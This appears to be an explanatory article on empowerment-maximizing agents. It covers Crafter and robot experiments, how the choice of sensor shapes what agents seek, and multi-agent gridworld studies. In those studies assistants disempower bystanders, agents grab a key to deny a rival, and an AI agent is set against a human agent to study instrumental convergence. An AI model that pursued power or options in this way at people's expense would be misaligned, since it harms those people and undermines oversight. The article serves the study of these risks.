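The classifier's only input is what the sensor covers. In Crafter, the sensor covers only the inventory, so the agent gets no reward for controlling its hunger or health.

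### An ant, a ball and three cubes

Ji and colleagues trained five agents from scratch for each of the four settings and tested each agent in 128 new, randomized environments. The "ant" is a simulated four-legged robot in a walled arena.

| Setting | Sensor | What the seeking policy does | What the skills do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Entire state (42 features) | Walks to the center of the arena and stays | Walk away in different directions |
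| Ant with ball | Position of the ball | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble the ball in different directions |
| Gripper with three cubes | Positions of the cubes | Moves behind the cubes and stays | Knock the cubes in different directions |
| Crafter | Inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Make more tools, mine, build and fight |

The ball started in the center of the arena, near the ant, so an ant that simply preferred the center would also have ended up near the ball. That explanation is unlikely, because this agent's sensor ignores the ant's own position and its skills sent the ball in different directions. But starting the ball elsewhere would have ruled it out.

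The three cubes started in a corner, far from the gripper. The gripper moved around behind them, where, according to the paper, it has easy access to them. It may have done this because pushing from the open side would press the cubes against the walls.

Ji and colleagues describe the two phases of an episode as accruing and spending power. Estimated empowerment rises while the seeking policy is in control and falls once a skill takes over. For example, it falls after an ant kicks the ball away, because the ant can't immediately kick it again. The published curves come from one training run, with four skills per setting.

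The fall is consistent with the skill policy's reward, which depends on reaching a recognizable result and not on what the agent can still do afterward. This complicates the evidence from Crafter, because only the seeking policy tries to keep and gain options, and it controls at most the first 100 steps of a test episode that can last 1,000. In one episode that the paper shows in detail, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Starting from that point, the agent used various skills to sleep and wake up, make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace and defeat an enemy. The wood, table and sword are the clearest evidence that the agent acquires options, and the later results show what it could do once it had those items.

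### Seven or eight achievements out of 22

The Crafter agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode after a billion training steps, counting both phases. Ji and colleagues put the best earlier agent without access to the game's reward at about 5.5. That agent, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), was rewarded for actions whose consequences were hard to predict. Unlike empowerment, such a reward doesn't depend on whether the agent can choose among the possible futures.

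Both agents had an official budget of a billion steps, but the newer one used more simulation. To train its classifier, the program copied states in which a skill had begun and ran fresh skills from them. This added about 0.9 simulated steps for each step that counted toward the budget. The extra steps trained only the classifier, not the two policies, so they may not account for much of the difference.

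The empowerment-maximizing agent gets much further than random play, but not nearly as far as an agent with a reward for each achievement. In Hafner's benchmark, where each achievement adds one point and lost health subtracts a little, a random agent scores 2.1 and human experts score 14.3. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, rewrote the game to run about 250 times faster, and the empowerment-maximizing agent played this version. They trained an ordinary agent on the game's own reward, and it earned about 90 percent of the maximum within a billion steps. At five steps per second, a person would need more than six years to play that many steps.

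In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had adults, children and several kinds of agents play Crafter. People whose play showed more empowerment also tended to unlock more achievements, which seem a sensible external check on empowerment because most of them give the player new materials or tools. However, none of the agents was trained to maximize empowerment. The empowerment measure also added up the control a player had experienced in every situation so far, so players who had seen more of the game scored higher partly for that reason.

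### When achievements and empowerment come apart

One variant of the algorithm unlocked more than nine achievements, although it no longer estimated empowerment. It differed in how it rewarded skills. The classifier first computes a raw score, which grows as the agent's state moves further in a direction associated with the skill. The program then subtracts the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over all skills to turn the raw score into a measure of information.

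Suppose an agent on a line has two skills, "left" and "right", and its raw score is the distance it has moved in its skill's direction. If the agent moves five units instead of two, its raw score grows by a factor of 2.5. The corrected reward rises only from 0.97 to 1.00 bits, because after two units the classifier is already almost certain which skill the agent was following. The correction therefore removes most of the incentive to go further once the skills are easy to tell apart.

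Ji and colleagues therefore start with raw scores to make the agent explore and phase in the correction later. In Crafter, a full training run lasts 2 billion steps. The correction starts at 600 million steps and reaches full strength at 1.6 billion, so it is at 40 percent strength at 1 billion. An agent with the full correction from the start learned far fewer achievements, and the variant that learned more than nine achievements never used the correction.

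A different variant also reached high achievement scores while its empowerment estimates collapsed, so the number of achievements is weak evidence that an agent is maximizing empowerment. The results suggest that acquiring achievements in Crafter depends heavily on the early push to explore.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, show what can happen without such a push. Their gridworld agent starts in a corner room whose only exit is a bottleneck of walls and lava. When its only reward was one-step empowerment, it stayed in its starting state and never died. A second agent, which learned a model of the world from images, explored the starting room but never got through the bottleneck. When the first agent was also rewarded for learning how the world works, it explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable places once it had recognized them. A one-step horizon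 gives an agent little reason to leave a room, so the lack of curiosity may be only part of the explanation.

### Shelters and survival

Early in one of five Crafter training runs, the agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables. Ji and colleagues call this a house and report that agents build such houses at night, when enemies appear. Images from the other four runs also show objects that the agents had placed. Each image comes from a selected episode, and the researchers don't report how often agents build, whether they build more when enemies are near, or whether agents that build live longer.

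These missing rates matter because the agent could have another reason to build. Placing a plant or a table uses up materials, which changes the inventory, and the inventory is the classifier's only input. A skill can therefore earn reward by placing objects even when no zombie is nearby. Ji and colleagues list house building among the skills, so a house is also not direct evidence about the policy that seeks empowerment. One could test whether the houses are a response to danger by removing the zombies and checking whether the agents still build as many.

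Agents trained without an empowerment objective also build shelters. Hafner observed that agents trained on the game's own reward, which includes a small penalty for lost health, built houses, bridges and tunnel systems.

The evidence for dodging and killing enemies also consists of individual episodes, without survival times. Still, there is good reason to expect the seeking policy to be cautious, because it receives its estimated empowerment as a reward at every step while the agent is alive and nothing after the agent dies. As long as the estimates are positive, this works like a reward for survival that is larger when the agent is well equipped.

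This also helps explain why the agent that Ji and colleagues rewarded only for staying alive didn't learn the more complex crafting. Both agents had a reason to avoid death, but only the empowerment-maximizing agent had a reason to collect things it didn't need for survival. The paper gives no numbers on which agent lived longer. It could be either one, because a sword helps against zombies but looking for materials takes the agent into caves with skeletons.

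### Earlier methods and the main ablations

Ji and colleagues also trained agents with two earlier methods, Mohamed and Rezende's from 2015 and LatentGCE, in the three robot settings. With both methods, the ant barely moved when the sensor covered its entire state. The 2015 method was no better than LatentGCE at reliably bringing the ant to the ball. The grippers disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them. The team did not run either method in Crafter, so the comparison there is only with agents that pursue other goals.

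Both earlier methods are open-loop, meaning they use sequences of motor commands that don't adjust to feedback. The sequences have 30 commands in the 2015 method and 100 in LatentGCE. A walking robot has much less control if it can't correct its balance, so part of the difference may come from the lack of feedback rather than from poor estimates.

To find out which parts of their own algorithm matter, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time and trained three agents for each variant:

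- **No handover.** The two policies trained in separate episodes, both from the usual starting position. The seeking policy then ended up far from the center of the arena and from the cubes, and it collected few achievements in Crafter. The skills had never practiced in the places that the seeking policy might visit, so the estimates there were unreliable.
- **A more flexible classifier.** In the standard version, the classifier has to recognize a skill from the direction in which the state changes. Without this restriction, the skills hardly moved the ball. Over the whole training period the ball entered 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard version.
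- **A different choice of starting states.** The classifier can learn only from states in which a skill began, which matches the definition of empowerment, or from pairs of states anywhere along a skill's path. In the ant setting, the first option produced high estimates but an agent that hardly moved. In Crafter, the second option caused the collapse of the estimates.

The ant in the last variant scored highly without doing much, because even tiny differences in the robot's state count in full, as they do for a pendulum simulated without noise. Ji and colleagues add noise to the states that the classifier sees in the robot settings, which hides the smallest differences, but the ant could still exploit the remaining ones. They eventually used the path-based classifier for the robots and the stricter one for Crafter. The four successes therefore come from two versions of the algorithm, and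 someone with a new task would have to find out which version suits it.

### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

The algorithm has to try out its skills to learn what they can do. Doing this on a real robot may be slow or dangerous, but recordings of earlier behavior are often available. Garg and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *Scaling Empowered Agents*, developed a way to estimate empowerment from such recordings alone.

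The difficulty is that a recording shows what a robot did but not which skill, if any, it was carrying out. Their method therefore imagines 50 skills and predicts where each would lead by chaining together single recorded steps. If pᶻ(s₊ | s, a) is the probability that skill z leads to the future state s₊ after action a in state s, then

pᶻ(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · [1 if s₊ = s, otherwise 0] + γ · average of pᶻ(s₊ | s′)

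where s′ is the next state. Each recorded step supplies an s, an a and an s′, so the prediction can cover a long journey that no recording contains in full. The method then adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures as different as possible, while keeping their actions close to the recorded ones. How well one can tell the 50 futures apart gives the estimate, which can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits.

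The resulting maps help separate the effect of the ball from the effect of the center. Garg and colleagues placed the ball away from the center in one map and in a corner in another. In both, the ant's estimated empowerment was highest right around the ball. In a maze without a ball, the estimates peaked at two junctions and were low in dead ends.

The estimates also rise and fall along recorded movements, in a pattern that resembles building up empowerment and then using it. They rise as an ant walks up to the ball, drop sharply when it kicks the ball away, stay low while the ball is out of reach, and rise again as the ant catches up. The movements come from existing recordings, so the ant wasn't trying to maximize anything, and the pattern comes from the situation. However, the two research teams overlap and their methods share many ideas.

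When a robot arm was given a cube, estimated empowerment rose as the gripper approached and grasped the cube, but fell when the arm lifted it. Garg and colleagues explain that the gripper has to stay closed to hold the cube, which leaves the arm with fewer choices. The estimate rose again when the arm put the cube down and let go, because it could then either move away or pick the cube up again. An agent that maximized these estimates would probably acquire the cube only in the sense of staying within reach of it, without carrying it around. The gripper in the other study similarly stayed beside its three cubes.

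Poor data can invert the map. In one set of recordings, nearly every ant near the ball was dribbling it. When the method had to stay very close to the recorded actions, all 50 imagined skills also involved dribbling, and the map showed a low point exactly where the ball was. Loosening this restriction by a factor of ten restored the peak. An agent that relied on the faulty map would have avoided the ball, the most useful object in the arena.

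Garg and colleagues also used their empowerment estimates to help agents explore on the way to a goal. Every action earned a bonus based on the highest empowerment reached at any point in the same episode, so an agent had a reason to visit a junction, for example, but lost nothing by moving on. If empowerment had simply been added to the reward, the agents might have stayed in a good position instead of continuing to the goal. Massari and colleagues had rewarded each step separately in 2021, with mixed results.

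The researchers tested the bonus on nine combinations of task and recorded data, with five training runs each. Agents with the bonus learned faster and succeeded more often than agents without it in five of the nine, including the two that involved moving a cube. The bonus made little difference in the other four, which included both soccer tasks. The researchers picked the best of three bonus sizes for each combination, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would if the size had been chosen in advance.

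## Which parts of the world count as options

In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues described empowerment as measuring the options "available and visible" to an organism. An agent gains no empowerment from things it can't affect or from effects that never reach its sensor. The choice of sensor therefore determines what an empowerment-maximizing agent takes and protects.

### A box the agent may or may not sense

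Klyubin and colleagues separated the two conditions in one of their first experiments, in 2005, which Salge and colleagues describe in their survey. An agent moves on a two-dimensional grid with a box in the center. It can step in four directions or stand still, and it looks five steps ahead. Depending on the version, the box either moves when the agent walks into it or blocks the agent's path. The sensor always detects the agent's position, and in some versions it also detects the box's position.

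The four combinations produce three different maps. If the agent can push the box and sense it, empowerment is highest near the box. If it can push the box but not sense it, the map is flat, as though there were no box. If the box is fixed, empowerment is slightly lower around it because the box is in the way, whether or not the agent can sense it.

One can check this by counting. On a grid without walls, an agent in line with the box can bring about this many distinguishable outcomes in five steps:

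| Steps to the box | Fixed box, sensed or not | Pushable box, not sensed | Pushable box, sensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 (5.86 bits) | 61 (5.93 bits) | 179 (7.48 bits) |
| 2 | 58 (5.86 bits) | 61 (5.93 bits) | 108 (6.75 bits) |
| 3 | 58 (5.86 bits) | 61 (5.93 bits) | 76 (6.25 bits) |
| 4 | 59 (5.88 bits) | 61 (5.93 bits) | 64 (6.00 bits) |
| 5 | 60 (5.91 bits) | 61 (5.93 bits) | 61 (5.93 bits) |
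| 6 or more | 61 (5.93 bits) | 61 (5.93 bits) | 61 (5.93 bits) |

The agent can push a box equally well whether or not it senses the box. But with the wider sensor, ending in the same cell with the box in a different place counts as a separate outcome. A greedy agent would therefore walk up to the box from five cells away. Once there, it would have no reason to push, because it scores 179 outcomes whether it moves the box along or stands still beside it.

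Mohamed and Rezende repeated the experiment in 2015 with an agent that received only images, again with a horizon of five steps. They mapped empowerment in an empty room and in rooms with either a fixed box, a movable box or a row of four movable boxes. Empowerment was low around the fixed box and high around the movable ones. They concluded that using images removes the need to choose a sensor by hand, since the agent takes account of every object in view.

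The program needed no explicit information about the box, but a camera is also a sensor, so everything it shows counts, useful or not, and anything hidden is left out. The replication confirms that being able to move the box matters, but it had no condition in which the agent could push a box without seeing it, so the evidence that sensing matters comes from the original experiment.

### An ant, a ball and an inventory

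In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues restrict the sensor because an agent could otherwise score highly by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables". The clearest example is their simulated ant, which went to the ball when the sensor covered only the ball, but went to the center of the arena when the sensor covered its entire state, including the ball's position. Including the ball wasn't enough to make the ant seek it out, presumably because the ant could already produce so many different states with its own body that the ball added little.

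The comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensor, because the researchers also moved the ant's starting point and the ball. The ball lay 1.5 meters beyond the center when the sensor covered the entire state.

In Crafter, the sensor covered only the 12 features of the inventory. Ji and colleagues explain that they didn't want the agent to be empowered over its health, hunger or thirst, because it would then learn to control those values precisely, including how to lower its health. Empowerment doesn't distinguish good values from bad ones, so the designers had to choose which kinds of control they wanted, and they did so through the sensor. An agent that could set its health to any of ten levels would have 3.32 bits of control over it, even though nine of those levels are worse than the best one.

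### Sensors that make neighbors attractive

The choice of sensors can make agents gather together. In the 2007 paper *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv studied groups of agents on a grid. In one experiment, each agent's sensors measured the density of other agents in the directions around it. In some of the resulting patterns, which Salge and colleagues reproduce, the agents gather into structures instead of spreading out.

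An agent alone in empty space may be able to reach 61 cells, but it gets the same density reading in all of them, so its empowerment is log 1 = 0. Near other agents, moving changes the reading, which gives the agent options. If the others surround it too tightly, it can't move and loses those options. The structures form because agents need both neighbors to sense and room to move.

The agents were useful to each other only in this way. If they had been able to sense their own positions, their neighbors would have been just obstacles, like the fixed box. The researchers obtained the patterns by evolving the agents' behavior to increase each agent's own empowerment, so the patterns show what behavior would serve such agents well. They don't show that an agent following the greedy rule from any starting position would join a cluster.

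A designer could also select an agent's sensor by searching for the one that gives the most empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues tried this with an agent on an infinite grid, where the concentration of a marker substance falls with distance from the center. The agent carries several detectors at fixed positions relative to its body and senses only which detector has the highest concentration. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs found so far, arranged the detectors to maximize four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each detector.

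The best arrangement of detectors depended on where the agent started. For an agent seven or more cells from the center, the algorithm placed a patch of detectors over the center, which gave the agent a rough position in two dimensions. For an agent much farther out, the detectors formed a line that indicated only a direction. The method adapts sensibly to what an agent can distinguish from its starting place, but it scores arrangements only by how many outcomes the agent can distinguish, and a designer usually also cares which outcomes those are.

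### Options that nobody needs

Suppose an agent's sensor covers a dial with 1,000 settings, and the agent can select any of them in one move. The dial alone gives the agent 9.97 bits of empowerment, while a key that doubles the number of cells it can reach adds 1 bit. An agent that had to choose between them would stay at the dial, even if the dial weren't connected to anything.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* discusses this problem using a switch with many settings, and compares the problem to people's fascination with computer games. A notebook could have the same effect. A robot that writes ten letters, each chosen from 26, can produce any of 26¹⁰ pages, which gives it 47 bits of empowerment, and it does best by writing letters at random. Both examples are arguments rather than experiments, but they follow directly from the definition of empowerment.

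The article suggests changing the environment, because changing the agent probably won't solve the problem. Each action would use energy, and when energy ran low, the agent's motors would become unreliable or some of its actions would stop working. This would reduce its empowerment, so it would have to leave the switch to recharge. Other agents could also interrupt it, unless they were predictable or kept to their own toys. These constraints would probably make an agent forage if its horizon was long enough to include running out of energy. But they wouldn't make the switch less attractive, so the agent would have the same reason to return to it after recharging.

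In continuous worlds, an agent doesn't even need a dial. Consider an agent whose action A is a number and whose sensor reads S′ = A + noise. If the actions have variance P, the noise has variance N and both follow a bell curve, the reading carries

I(A; S′) = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

bits about the action. When the typical action is 100 times as large as the typical noise, this is 6.64 bits. Every further tenfold reduction in the noise adds about 3.32 bits, and without noise the information is infinite. A robot that moves one joint by imperceptible amounts could then have as much empowerment as one that can walk anywhere.

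Researchers can prevent this by limiting the range of the actions and adding noise to the sensor, as Ji and colleagues did with the ant. The noise sets the smallest difference between sensor readings that counts, so choosing the noise level is part of choosing the sensor.

### How far empowerment predicts usefulness

Whether an option is worthless depends on what someone may later want from the agent. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues make this precise with the theorem mentioned at the start. The theorem concerns an agent that first acquires its skills, then learns which states carry a reward, and then uses the best skill. Let J(s) be the agent's expected return from state s, averaged over all the rewards it might face.

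The rewards are random. Each state's reward comes independently from a bell curve with a mean of zero and, in the simplest case, a variance equal to the number of states. An agent that can't choose between different futures therefore earns zero on average. For a world with finitely many states, Ji and colleagues prove that

J(s) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s) / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

The right-hand side is about half the information in nats. The proof has two steps. First, the best skill earns at least as much as any single skill and at least as much as the average of all skills, so the agent gains whenever a skill's future differs from the average future. Second, the size of these differences limits how much information the skills can carry.

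The guarantee is often far below the expected return. If an agent can go to any of four end points with certainty, and only the end points count, it has 2 bits of empowerment. The theorem guarantees a return of 0.69, but the expected return is 2.06. With 16 end points, the guarantee is about 1.4 and the expected return is 7.06. Ji and colleagues also found that the guarantee gets looser as the number of end points grows, and tighter as each action leads more reliably to its target.

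The theorem gives only a lower limit, so a state with more empowerment can still be less useful. In the counterexample, one state leads to two reliable end points and another leads to three unreliable ones, where the agent hits its target only 77 percent of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two. The state with two end points has 1 bit of empowerment and an expected return of 0.80. The state with three has only 0.57 bits but an expected return of 0.95, so it is the better place to wait for a task.

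This reversal depends on how Ji and colleagues scale the rewards, which makes them vary more when there are more end points. If the rewards always had a standard deviation of 1, the expected returns would be 0.56 with two end points and 0.55 with three, and empowerment would rank the states correctly. But empowerment could still rank states incorrectly with this scaling. If the agent hit its target 80 percent of the time with three end points, its expected return would be 0.59, more than the 0.56 from two, even though its empowerment would be only 0.66 bits.

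The theorem also treats every state as equally likely to matter. Under that assumption the dial has value, because a reward is as likely to depend on its setting as on which room the agent is in. We call the dial worthless because we have information about rewards that the agent lacks.

Ji and colleagues show that when rewards do favor certain states, the guarantee shrinks by a factor of √λ, where λ is the variance of the reward in the direction in which it varies least. If the rewards never vary in some direction, λ is zero and the guarantee disappears. For example, suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 end points that always give the same reward as each other. It has nearly 10 bits of empowerment if it can get there quickly, but its choice doesn't affect its reward. And if only the three unreliable end points ever gave a reward, an empowerment-maximizing agent would still prefer the state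 with the two reliable ones.

In continuous worlds, empowerment can be a poor measure of an agent's usefulness even if no place is special, because nearby places usually have similar value. Suppose the reward changes by at most 1 per meter, and a skill takes the agent to its end point in one step. With a discount factor of 0.95, 1,024 end points within a centimeter of some spot give the agent 9.5 bits of empowerment, but the returns of any two skills differ by at most 0.019. Two end points ten meters apart give it 0.95 bits, but their returns can differ by as much as 9.5. Packing more end points into the same centimeter can increase empowerment without limit, but it doesn't make the agent any more useful.

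### Acquisition by design and damage without cost

The Crafter experiment used the inventory as the agent's sensor, which made materials and tools matter by design. An agent with this sensor would probably gather them, so its gathering is weaker evidence for a general tendency to acquire things than it first appears.

The agent's behavior also depends on whether it can use up what it gathers and how much it can carry, because the sensor doesn't reward a large inventory as such. Suppose an agent next to a tree can take one piece of wood, use one up or do nothing on each of five steps, and its sensor counts the pieces it holds. If it starts with no wood, it can end up with zero to five pieces, which makes six possible outcomes. If it starts with five pieces, it can end up with zero to ten, which makes eleven, so it has a reason to gather wood. If it couldn't use wood up, it would have six outcomes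 however much it held, and it would gain nothing by gathering. If it could use wood up but carry at most ten pieces, a full load would also leave only six outcomes, so it would do best to stop at five.

One could measure how much the sensor contributes by giving the Crafter agent a sensor for something else, such as its position, and checking whether it still makes tools. Ji and colleagues varied the classifier and the training schedule in Crafter but kept the inventory sensor. The earlier block-world experiments are better evidence on this point. Their sensor measured only the agent's position, and the agent still picked up blocks, because it could use them to reach more places.

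An agent's reason to protect an object also depends on whether it senses the object. If the pushable box jams while the agent is next to it, an agent that senses the box can reach 58 outcomes instead of 179, a loss of 1.63 bits. An agent that doesn't sense the box goes from 61 outcomes to 58, a loss of 0.07 bits, and only because the box now blocks its way. This second agent would lose nothing if the box jammed out of its reach. The flying agent that destroyed its blocks was in a similar position, since only its own location counted as an outcome.

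Damage outside the sensor still lowers the agent's empowerment if it later reduces control over what the sensor covers. The Crafter agent's sensor leaves out its health, but the agent still has a reason to stay alive, because it can't change its inventory once it is dead. It has no such reason to spare an animal or plant it will never use.

Widening the sensor to cover everything of value would be only a partial remedy, because it would bring back the dials and notebooks. A wide enough sensor also makes empowerment useless as a guide. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that senses every action it has taken. With five actions to choose from at each of five steps, it can produce 3,125 distinguishable histories from any cell, so every cell scores the same 11.61 bits.

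The agent also would not value the added things for the reasons people do. If it could break a vase and its sensor covered the vase, an intact vase would give it two possible outcomes, whole or broken, and a broken vase only one. It would keep the vase whole to preserve that choice, and making the vase unbreakable would reduce its options as much as breaking it would.

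## Other agents in the same world

If a second agent is added to the row with the key, either agent can reduce the other's empowerment by taking the key. In one example, both agents start in cell 3, only the agent holding the key can pass the door, and the horizon is five steps. While the key is on the floor, each agent can reach seven cells. Once one of them picks it up, that agent can reach eight cells and the other only six. The agent with the key gains 0.19 bits of empowerment, and the other loses 0.22.

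A rival can also make the key attractive when it otherwise wouldn't be. With a horizon of 12 or more steps, the solitary agent was indifferent to the key because it could always fetch it later. If a rival has an even chance of taking the key first, waiting leaves the agent with an expected empowerment of at most 3.02 bits, while taking the key now gives it 3.46 bits. An agent whose world model includes the rival would therefore take the key.

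When several agents each maximize their own empowerment, the outcome depends heavily on the scenario. In their survey, Salge and colleagues describe situations in which one agent can gain only what another loses, and others in which selfish agents all end up with high empowerment. In a third kind, the agents' strategies settle into something like a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

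### A world rebuilt for one body

In the block-world experiment with three bodies, Salge and colleagues also measured how well each rebuilt world would suit the other two bodies. At each turn of a typical run, they put an agent with a different body in the builder's place and estimated how many places it could reach.

By turn 1,000, the climbing agent had built a world that gave the other two bodies less empowerment than it gave the climber. The other bodies' scores varied wildly during construction, and between turns 500 and 600 the climber accidentally produced a world that suited a flyer well. The flying agent's world also suited the other two bodies poorly. The non-climbing agent changed its world little, and both other bodies could reach more places there than it could, though fewer than in the worlds they had rebuilt for themselves.

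If a replacement agent scores lower than the builder, that doesn't prove the building did any harm, since the non-climbing agent scored below the others even in a world it had hardly changed. The replacement also starts wherever the builder is. If the builder can fly, that may be in midair above a cleared shaft, and a replacement that can't fly would fall to the bottom.

A second agent with the same body as the builder would benefit, because it could use the staircase the builder left behind. Salge and colleagues contrast this with an agent that walks to the middle of a maze, which improves its own position but leaves nothing for a successor. Salge and Polani had suggested in 2013 that a group of such agents might improve their world together, like insects building a hive. This is plausible for agents that need the same things and have room to share them. But the second agent was hypothetical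 and never competed with the builder for blocks or space.

### Helping one person at another's expense

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used Disempower-Grid, a test suite of small gridworlds that a user, a bystander and an assistant share. The user and the bystander are simulated people who take the shortest path to their goals, and each gets a new goal after reaching one. Walls and boxes can block their way. The assistant doesn't know anyone's goal, and its reward is the user's empowerment, not its own or the bystander's.

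The measure is a form of effective empowerment. It estimates how much a person's next move, chosen at random, reveals about where that person will be three steps later if everyone moves randomly in the meantime. To find the assistant's effect on the bystander, the researchers compare it with an assistant that acts at random:

bystander's loss = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

Here J is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. A positive loss means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

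The researchers generated 100 layouts of five by five cells for each of four sets of abilities. They also trained assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
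| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. The 96 percent figure is for the assistant that infers goals, so it isn't evidence about empowerment maximization.

The rates for the empowerment-maximizing assistant don't show that helping one person usually disempowers another. The definition of disempowerment counts any loss, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could disempower it slightly in about half of the layouts, and three of the four rates are below that. The layouts also weren't a neutral sample, because the program that generated them always started the user where boxes could trap it.

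Individual layouts are better evidence that helping the user can hurt a bystander. Yang and colleagues examined some of the worst cases, training five assistants for each. In one, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get there. In another, it arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way, though not in every training run. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner. The assistant could have freed it by moving a box but didn't, because that never helped the user.

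Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which such losses must occur. Call an action a tradeoff if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ, compared with the random assistant. Let η be the total extra weight that the trained assistant gives to tradeoffs over an episode, and let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

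ηδ > ε

For example, ten extra tradeoffs that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.1 bits outweigh any other gains of less than 1 bit. This is mostly arithmetic, but it explains why the same layout can be harmless with one assistant and harmful with another. The layout only provides opportunities for tradeoffs, and the assistant's objective determines how often it takes them.

The low rate in the last row is surprising, because freezing someone is the most direct way to take away their control. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment-maximizing assistant has little reason to do it, since its calculation already treats the bystander's movement as random. This explanation is not fully convincing, because random movement nearby lowers the user's empowerment even if the assistant expects it, as the two-disk experiment showed. Freezing the bystander could therefore still help.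 The rate may be low partly because the baseline, a random assistant with the same ability, also freezes the bystander occasionally.

#### What carries over to agents that empower themselves

The same tradeoffs arise regardless of whose empowerment the agent maximizes. An agent that maximizes its own would have no reason to free a trapped bystander unless it gained something by doing so, and it would accept any loss to others that didn't reduce its own control.

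The rates and some of the behaviors don't carry over to agents that maximize their own empowerment. The assistant could stand in a narrow passage indefinitely because its objective didn't include its own freedom of movement. For an agent that maximizes its own empowerment over three steps, a spot with walls on both sides is usually a bad place to wait. Such an agent would block the bystander's goal only if the goal were also a good position for the agent.

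#### Counting both people

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 further layouts, in which the user and the bystander had to pick up a key before they could enter their goals. The assistant that considered only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts, far more often than in the main experiment. In about half of the 106, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment an average of about 2 percent above its level with a random assistant. In the rest, it made no significant difference.

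The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user reached its own less often. Equal weights are only one possible choice, and Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer to whose interests should come first. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues ran agents that maximize their own empowerment while others do the same. They treat the effects of other agents as noise. For an agent with a single sensor reading, their formula becomes

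E = ½ log₂(1 + P / (N + Q))

where P is the strength of the agent's own effect on the reading, N is the sensor noise and Q is the strength of the other agents' effect. If P is 15 and N is 1, an undisturbed agent has 2 bits of empowerment. A neighbor with an effect of 4 reduces this to 1 bit. An agent can therefore gain either by strengthening its own effect or by moving to a state where its neighbor has less influence on it.

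How much each agent disturbs the others depends on what it might do, so the program finds the best distribution of possible actions for each agent in turn, holding the others' distributions fixed, and repeats this until no distribution changes. Each agent then applies the greedy rule, assuming the others do nothing during that step.

The first experiment has two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent has a motor at its own hinge, senses only its own angle and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. The researchers varied the strength of both motors. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon's pull constrained the weaker agent. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could rise together, but each agent generally had less empowerment than the dominant agent in an unequal pair. If both motors were too weak,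 neither pendulum rose.

The researchers then changed the right agent's objective so that it maximized the left agent's empowerment. The left pendulum now got upright over a much larger range of motor strengths. A stronger right motor, which could have held the left pendulum back, helped it up instead.

The unequal pair is the clearest case of an agent that maximizes its own empowerment and ends up well placed while another is held back. The stronger agent's sensor doesn't measure the weaker one's angle, so the stronger agent gains nothing from the other's position as such. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the weaker agent lost, because it uses a helpful neighbor as the comparison. A neighbor with its motor switched off would be a fairer baseline, since the weight at the other end of the tendon might be enough to hold a weak pendulum down.

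### A flock that splits in two

In the second experiment, 125 agents move at constant speed on a plane. Each tends to turn toward the average direction of its neighbors, as in a standard model of flocking, but can also steer. Each agent senses only its own direction.

Without steering, the flock soon moves in a single direction and average empowerment falls steadily, because an agent surrounded by aligned neighbors has little influence over its own direction. When every agent steers to maximize its own empowerment, the average stays much higher, and the agents stay together in a band with two streams moving in opposite directions. The usual measure of order in a flock is the length of the average direction vector, which is 1 if all agents move the same way. Here it stays near 0 because the two streams cancel out.

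On average, the agents in this flock kept more control than they would have had by following the flock. No group visibly gained at another's expense, but because the published figures are averages, some agents may have lost control while others gained it.

In a variant with 100 agents, one is the leader and all the others maximize its empowerment. They align with one another while the leader moves in the opposite direction, and the leader's empowerment rises. Shah and colleagues describe the group as sacrificing its own freedom of direction. The group loses this freedom because of the objective the researchers gave it, not because of anything the leader does.

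### Blocking a corridor

The single-agent maps couldn't show whether a doorway is more attractive when an agent can use it to keep others out. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied a similar question in a 31-cell maze with two agents. Agent H represents a human and Agent A a powerful AI. Harris and simonsdsuo measured POWER instead of empowerment. POWER is the reward per step that an agent can expect from a state onward if it has learned to pursue its goal well, averaged over many randomly drawn goals.

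H learns first, and the researchers then freeze its behavior while A learns to do as well as possible in response to it. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that human behavior seems fixed. The two agents' goals are drawn independently, so neither has a built-in reason to help or harm the other.

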